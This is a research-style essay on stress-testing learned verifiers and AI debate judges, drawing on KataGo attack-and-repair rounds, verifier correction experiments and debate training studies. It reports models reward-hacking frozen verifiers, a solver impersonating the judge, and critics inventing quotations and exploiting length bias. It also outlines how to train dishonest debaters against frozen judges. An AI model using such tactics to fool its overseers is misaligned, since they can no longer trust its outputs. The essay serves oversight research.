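Tseng and colleagues also alternated repairs and attacks themselves for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round they trained the program against the latest attacker, then continued training that attacker against the updated program. Only 18% of the program's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength. Training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days in total, far more than the 282 for repairs.

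| Round | Attacker training, in GPU-days | Most visits the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 1,005 | 512 |

The GPU-days alone show no clear trend, partly because the researchers stopped some attackers when they had done well enough and others when they were making too little progress or had reached a rough budget limit. Rounds 6 and 8 used few GPU-days, but their attackers never got beyond 16 visits. The first and last rounds suggest a real increase in the compute needed, since the attacker reached 1,024 visits in 238 GPU-days in round 1 but only 512 visits in 1,005 GPU-days in round 9. But the conditions had also changed. From round 4 the researchers made the program choose its moves more carefully during the attacker's training,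 and in round 9 they required a higher win rate before raising the number of visits above 256.

Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness as the *least* compute that any training method would need to produce an attacker that beats it at a given rate. Each successful attack sets only an upper limit on this minimum, so an attack that takes five times as long as the last one may just have gone badly. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly once the program searched more, which might have made the versions they attacked seem the most robust. The round-9 attacker then beat every version, including those three, even at 4,096 visits. It therefore makes sense to try each new attacker on all the earlier verifiers as well. If it beats one that had seemed robust, the earlier attack was too weak.

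The final program still defeated the attackers from all eight earlier rounds, probably because its training data included games from every round. But the round-9 attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. To test the program against an attacker from outside the loop, Tseng and colleagues trained one from the early non-cyclic checkpoint, which had never played the repaired versions. This new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the final program's compute.

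Whether the compute needed for a successful attack rose over the nine rounds depends on how much the program searches. At 256 visits, the fresh attacker was winning more than 60% of its games after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original cyclic attacker needed to learn to exploit the unrepaired program. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%, and its progress had stalled. A longer run might have changed this, since the original cyclic attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against high search.

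The fresh attacker and all the attackers in the nine rounds used versions of the cyclic attack, which differed in the size, position and shape of the ring and of the group inside it. A person who knows how to beat one version can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn to beat each one more or less separately. A verifier might generalise just as poorly. After training on solutions that wrongly divide 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25, it could learn to flag that step in problems about paint and still not check division anywhere else.

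The repairs also left the program weaker than its unrepaired version in direct play. At 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired version won 66% of its games against the final repaired one. For a verifier, the equivalent would be a fall in completeness.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's convolutional network made it vulnerable to cyclic attacks. They trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead. A cyclic attacker adapted to this program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original cyclic attacker, which had never played the program, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The new program had much less training than KataGo, so the comparison doesn't show which design is harder to attack. But it is evidence against the convolutional network being the cause, and it makes self-play a more likely one, because a program that only plays itself may never see the positions that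 would reveal its mistake.

Image classifiers had already gone through a similar cycle. *Position* (2025) describes a series of defences that were each designed to stop a specific attack and usually failed against other kinds.

### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

KataGo's history shows that a repaired system can defeat every attacker it has trained against and still lose to a newly trained one. This finding is probably the most likely to carry over to verifiers, because it depends on how neural networks generalise from examples of an attack. The compute percentages are much less likely to.

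The game value of Go is known, whereas the game value for a small verifier usually isn't. If the players alternate colours, a perfect Go player wins at least half of the games, so an attacker that wins 97% of its games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points relative to perfect play. KataGo also failed at things that amateurs can do, while the verifier in a prover-verifier game is deliberately weaker than the prover. If a repair fails, lack of ability is therefore a more likely cause for a verifier than for KataGo.

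The attackers also had different opportunities. A Go attacker can make only legal moves, but it has hundreds of turns to steer the game into an unusual position. A prover usually gets one attempt at a solution, which can be almost any text. The Go attackers could also consult KataGo's network before every move, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers learned from the verifier's scores for complete solutions. An attacker that could test partial solutions as it wrote them might do better.

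Repairs are also easier in Go, where the rules determine who won every game. For tasks without an answer key, somebody has to judge the attacker's solutions before the verifier can learn from them, and if those judgements are wrong, it will learn new mistakes.

KataGo's original training also had no opponent dedicated to finding its weaknesses, whereas a prover-verifier game has one from the start. The nine-round experiment is therefore the better comparison, and newly trained attackers could still beat the final program, at least when it didn't search very far.

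### Correcting the verifier during the attack

As another defence, Tseng and colleagues suggest continuing to update the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (preprint, September 2026), Reddy and Karmakar test a small version of this idea with verifiers.

Each task was to find a hidden program made of four simple arithmetic operations, such as doubling or adding 1. A candidate program's true score was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. The learned verifier estimated this score from the candidate's operations and which ones were next to each other, without running the program. It had trained on 1,000 random programs for each task. The attacker was a search, not a trained model. At each step, it tried 16 small changes to its current program and moved to the version the verifier scored highest. It ran for 250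 steps on each of 40 tasks.

Reddy and Karmakar compared three verifiers under this attack. The first stayed frozen. The second started out identical to the first, but every 25 steps they ran 25 of the programs the attacker had visited and retrained the verifier on the results. The third was sound because it ran every candidate.

| Verifier | True score of the attacker's program | Verifier's score minus true score |
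|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.178 | +0.037 |
| Repeatedly corrected | 0.297 | −0.101 |
| Sound | 0.869 | 0 |

The search against the frozen verifier stopped improving within about 15 steps. Reddy and Karmakar describe this as a hacked optimum, but the verifier overrated the attacker's programs by only 0.037 and gave them an average score of 0.215. The verifier seems to have failed mostly by underrating good programs, and only slightly by overrating bad ones. Correcting it improved the true score by two thirds and left it underrating the attacker's programs, but it was still far worse than the sound verifier. A verifier that only counts operations probably can't get much closer to the sound verifier's performance.

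A larger rerun, with 100 tasks, 300 steps and about 10 billion possible programs, shows exploitation more clearly. The frozen verifier overrated the attacker's programs by 0.26 to 0.28. Correction reduced this to between roughly 0 and 0.04 for three search methods, including one that deliberately moved to new kinds of program after each correction. The underrating from the smaller experiment did not recur. With the original search method, correction failed to improve the true score (0.207, against 0.211 for the frozen verifier). Reddy and Karmakar traced this to a fault in the attacker. After each correction, it compared new candidates with its current program's old score, which was now too high for anything to beat, so it stopped changing programs. When they recalculated that score after each correction, the true score rose to 0.282. Anyone who continues an attack after a repair could make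 the same mistake and conclude that the verifier is robust when the attacker is just stuck.

The corrected verifier in these experiments also had more training data than the frozen one, so some of its advantage might have come from the extra labels alone. In a separate experiment, 150 labels on programs that the verifier had ranked highly helped more than 1,500 labels on random programs, which suggests that the choice of examples matters. But choosing highly ranked programs gave no advantage with human-written Python code and a single verifier for many problems.

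Reddy and Karmakar also tested correction against a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which they trained by reinforcement learning for 400 steps to write code. Its reward was the score from a simple learned verifier, which makes it a score-only attacker. With a frozen verifier, the share of real tests that the code passed peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063, while the verifier's scores kept rising. When they retrained the verifier every 25 steps on the real test results for a tenth of the recent programs, the final share was 0.397. It was 0.288 when another language model supplied the labels instead of the tests. Those labels were off by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even inaccurate labels helped, though clearly less than real test results.

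This comparison used a single seed, and the verifier did not cause all of the fall. A model trained directly on the real test results also fell, from a peak of 0.687 to 0.460. The fall with the frozen verifier was far larger, so exploitation of the verifier remains the best explanation for most of it.

All of these experiments tested the corrected verifier against the same attacker whose outputs had been used to correct it. KataGo also looked robust against attackers whose outputs had been used to correct it. Reddy and Karmakar did not freeze a corrected verifier and train a new attacker against it. That test would show whether the corrections had made the verifier more robust in general or only against the original attacker.

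## Testing a frozen judge with new dishonest debaters

A sneaky prover that claims Shawna's father is 75 only has to convince the verifier. In a debate, an honest opponent can reply that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five times, and the judge can confirm this by rereading one line of the problem. A weak judge may therefore reach the right verdict on an argument that would have fooled it without the reply. But the opponent also makes a successful attack harder to interpret, because a dishonest debater can win either when the judge ignores a good objection or when the honest debater never raises one.

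### How a frozen opponent can inflate the result

Let $J(d,h)$ be the rate at which dishonest debater $d$ beats honest debater $h$ before the frozen judge. If an experimenter also freezes one honest debater, $h_0$, and trains a new dishonest debater against it, the highest win rate the new debater could reach is $\max_d J(d,h_0)$. But debate is supposed to work when both sides argue well, so the relevant measure of the judge and protocol is $\max_d\min_h J(d,h)$, the dishonest debater's best win rate when the honest debater always finds the best reply to its strategy.

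Since $h_0$ is only one of the possible honest debaters, it can't do better than the best of them:

$$J(d,h_0)\ge\min_h J(d,h)\quad\text{for every } d.$$

Taking the maximum over $d$ on both sides gives

$$\max_d J(d,h_0)\ge\max_d\min_h J(d,h).$$

The gap between the two can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $h_0$ has learned only to check arithmetic. A dishonest debater that claims 5 times 9 is 36 wins 10% of its debates, but one that misquotes the problem wins 70%, so the attacker learns to misquote. The experimenter then trains the honest debater against this attacker until the honest debater learns to quote the correct line. One judge accepts the correction, but another is swayed by confident language and mostly ignores the quote.

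| Attacker's win rate | No opponent | Frozen opponent | Retrained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that accepts the correction | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| Judge swayed by confident language | 90% | 70% | 65% |

An attack on the frozen pair gives 70% for both judges. With the first judge, the attack mostly exposes a gap in the opponent's training.

A weak attacker lowers the measured rate and a frozen opponent raises it, so the measurement could be above or below the rate that matters for the protocol.

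### Frozen, retrained and absent opponents

If the experimenter freezes both the judge and the honest debater, a successful attack shows that the pair is exploitable. This matters if somebody plans to deploy exactly this pair, but it doesn't show that the judge or the debate rules are at fault. A failed attack is more informative about the protocol. If even the strongest attacker can win only 5% of its debates against $h_0$, it can't win more than 5% against the best honest reply. As before, it is hard to know whether the attacker was strong.

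If the judge stays frozen while both debaters train, the honest debater can learn to answer each new trick. A dishonest debater that keeps winning is then stronger evidence against the judge or the rules, although the honest debater may still not have found the best reply. A dishonest debater that keeps losing may have trained badly. The two can also cycle through the same strategies, so the win rate at any one moment is unreliable. It therefore helps to finish by freezing the dishonest debater and training the honest one until it stops improving.

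The third option is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues its case to the judge without an opponent. This is the test from the earlier sections, with the judge as the verifier. A successful attack shows that one-sided arguments can fool the judge, but an opponent might have prevented it, as in the top row of the table. A failed attack is more informative if the rules of debate allow the honest side to stay silent and the judge treats silence like having no opponent. Consultancy is then a debate against a frozen opponent that always stays silent, so by the same inequality, the best consultant wins at least as often as the best dishonest debater facing the best reply.

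A dishonest debater can also argue against a correct answer. In many recent experiments, one model proposes a solution and the other criticises it. If the experimenter tests only dishonest proposers, a judge that always sides with the critic will look perfect. The experimenter therefore also needs to train a new critic that is rewarded for getting the judge to reject correct solutions.

### The claim under test

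In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models to debate each other, because pointing out a flaw in an argument should be easier than defending a lie against someone looking for flaws. In the notation above, they expect $\max_d\min_h J(d,h)$ to be low.

The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library the program uses. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

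The 2018 paper proved that, with perfect play, this kind of debate lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. Its only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The paper also warned that training could be unsafe even if the final equilibrium is aligned. A test that begins after training can't detect this problem.

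Perfect play is a demanding assumption because, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the original framework assumes the honest side can simulate an exponential number of steps. The minimum over $h$ therefore includes debaters that nobody could build. Restricting the minimum to feasible debaters can only raise the dishonest side's win rate, so the original claim could be true in theory but fail in practice.

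### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports such a failure from tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this *obfuscated argument* problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater supports a wrong answer with 20 subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. If the honest debater can challenge only one, it picks the false one 5% of the time, so the dishonest debater wins 95% of such debates. An honest debater with unlimited compute would find the false subclaim every time. The judge can't reject an argument just because the honest side says there is an error somewhere, since a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct 20-step argument.

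In a frozen-judge test, an obfuscated argument looks just like a flaw in the judge, and retraining the honest debater may not help. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could show the honest debater where the error is and repeat the debate. If the honest debater now wins, the judge can recognise the error and the difficulty is finding it. If it points to the error clearly and still loses, the flaw is in the judge.

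### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues offers a partial answer. In their protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The debaters repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach a claim a person can judge.

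The estimator no longer has to find the error. In the example with 20 subclaims, it can give each a probability of 95%. If the subclaims were independent, the chance that all 20 were true would be 36%, so these probabilities don't support the conclusion. To win, the prover has to show that a particular probability is wrong, but it doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

The disadvantage is that a correct argument can lose in the same way. If its conclusion depends on 20 steps that all have to be almost certain, small reductions in their probabilities are enough to defeat it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover can win only if it can find a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Soundness doesn't require stability. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem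 that came from an earlier definition of stability.)

Their equilibrium result makes strong assumptions about the players. The prover commits to a strategy first, and the estimator must then be able to play an approximate best response to any strategy the prover might choose. For soundness, the estimator may need somewhat more compute than the prover. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which is possible only once the prover's strategy is fixed.

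The theorem guarantees a good estimator for each fixed prover, not a single estimator that can withstand every future prover. The test freezes the estimator first and then trains a new prover against it, so a successful attack would not contradict the theorem. A fairer test would train the new prover, freeze it, and then train a new estimator with somewhat more compute. If the prover still won with false claims, either the estimator had not reached its best response or one of the theorem's other assumptions had failed.

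*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained both players with this protocol. The prover and estimator started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and debated answers to reading-comprehension questions, and larger models judged the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 iterations, updating the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. They report that the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies.

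They argue that scale was not the only problem, because gradient training doesn't reliably reach the equilibrium that the theory describes. Experiments with such a small model can't establish this claim. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability, and one update per iteration is unlikely to produce a best response. The result is better evidence that this training didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions than that the protocol fails when those assumptions hold.

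### Debaters optimised against a fixed judge

Early experiments selected debaters' arguments without training the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) sampled several arguments and kept those the judge found most convincing. The debaters could read a short story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and the advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. However, the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, whichever side they argued, so consultancy was a weak baseline.

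In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of task. Their judge, a GPT-4 Turbo model they had fine-tuned on earlier debates and consultancies, stayed fixed while the debaters trained. In each debate, one copy of the Llama model defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one.

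During training, the judge's accuracy in debates rose by 4 percentage points. It averaged 77% across checkpoints, so the dishonest side won about 23% of debates. Consultants also became more persuasive, and their win rate rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate at judging them. The debaters' success carried over to a different judge much better than the consultants' did, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned tricks specific to the judge they trained against.

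The rise in accuracy shows that training helped the honest side more than the dishonest side when one model played both. A model trained only to defend wrong answers might have improved more than the dishonest side did. It is also unclear how much the honest side's replies mattered, because the judge was just as accurate in one-round debates, where neither side could respond to the other. If most of the benefit comes from the judge hearing evidence for both answers, training the honest debater to write better rebuttals may do little against a new dishonest debater.

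Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger experiment, published in August 2026 as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model learned to play both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes it received, and the critic's was $1-r$. In a baseline without a critic, the solver received whatever reward the judge gave it, much like a score-only attacker.

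Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The two-point difference in peak accuracy between training with and without a critic is less convincing than the difference later in training, because Kenton and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same data they used to measure it.

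They also tried frozen critics in preliminary runs, and the solver did no better than with no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. That fits the inequality, since a solver can learn to exploit whatever a frozen critic misses.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in 2026 by selecting arguments without training the models. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, the group sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pair. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, and adding a critique prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference.

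The two results may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment picked the best of at most 20 solutions, which is far less optimisation than a long training run. A fixed critic may be good enough until the solver learns what the critic misses. The group says its results don't settle whether optimising the critic helps.

The same method could provide a low-compute version of the frozen-judge test. For each problem, an experimenter would keep only the wrong solutions and find the lowest score each one receives under any critique. The highest of these scores estimates how well a dishonest proposer can do against the best reply. Repeating the calculation with one fixed critique per solution estimates how well the proposer can do against a frozen opponent. Both estimates would cover only the sampled arguments, so they could miss exploits that training would find.

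### Critics that exploit the judge

In the DeepMind experiment, a critic with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. They also describe a concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

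When the judge had no hidden reasoning and was limited to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more accurate, although its replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. These critics were trained only to win, so a new one rewarded specifically for getting correct solutions rejected could do more damage.

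Kenton and colleagues tried a mild form of dishonesty, instructing the solver to give wrong answers while still rewarding it for convincing the judge. During training, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, because that was the easier way to win. A proper attack needs to reward only wrong answers, as the correctness-gated reward in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments does. Kenton and colleagues leave for future work the study of models that have learned to be misaligned.

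Another of their experiments shows that the honest side may be hard to train. They froze a solver and trained the critic to make the judge reach the correct verdict, whether that meant attacking the solution or supporting it, but progress was slow. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well, so it could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but struggled to persuade the judge. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. If the honest side has this problem in a test, the dishonest debater could keep winning without any obfuscation.

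To check whether training had converged, Kenton and colleagues had solvers and critics from checkpoints 5% of the training run apart play each other. The solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and the critic after about 25%, with no clear sign of cycling. But opponents from such close checkpoints would have learned similar strategies, so these matches can't show how either side would do against a newly trained attacker.

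None of these studies appears to have trained a new dishonest debater after the original training ended. The DeepMind setup would suit such a test because its mathematics problems have known answers. The experimenter could freeze the final judge and critic and train a new solver that earns reward only when the judge accepts a wrong answer. If the solver succeeded, the experimenter could then freeze it and train a new critic against it to see whether better objections would have changed the verdicts. A separate attack would be to train a critic against correct solutions, under the same word limit as in the original game.
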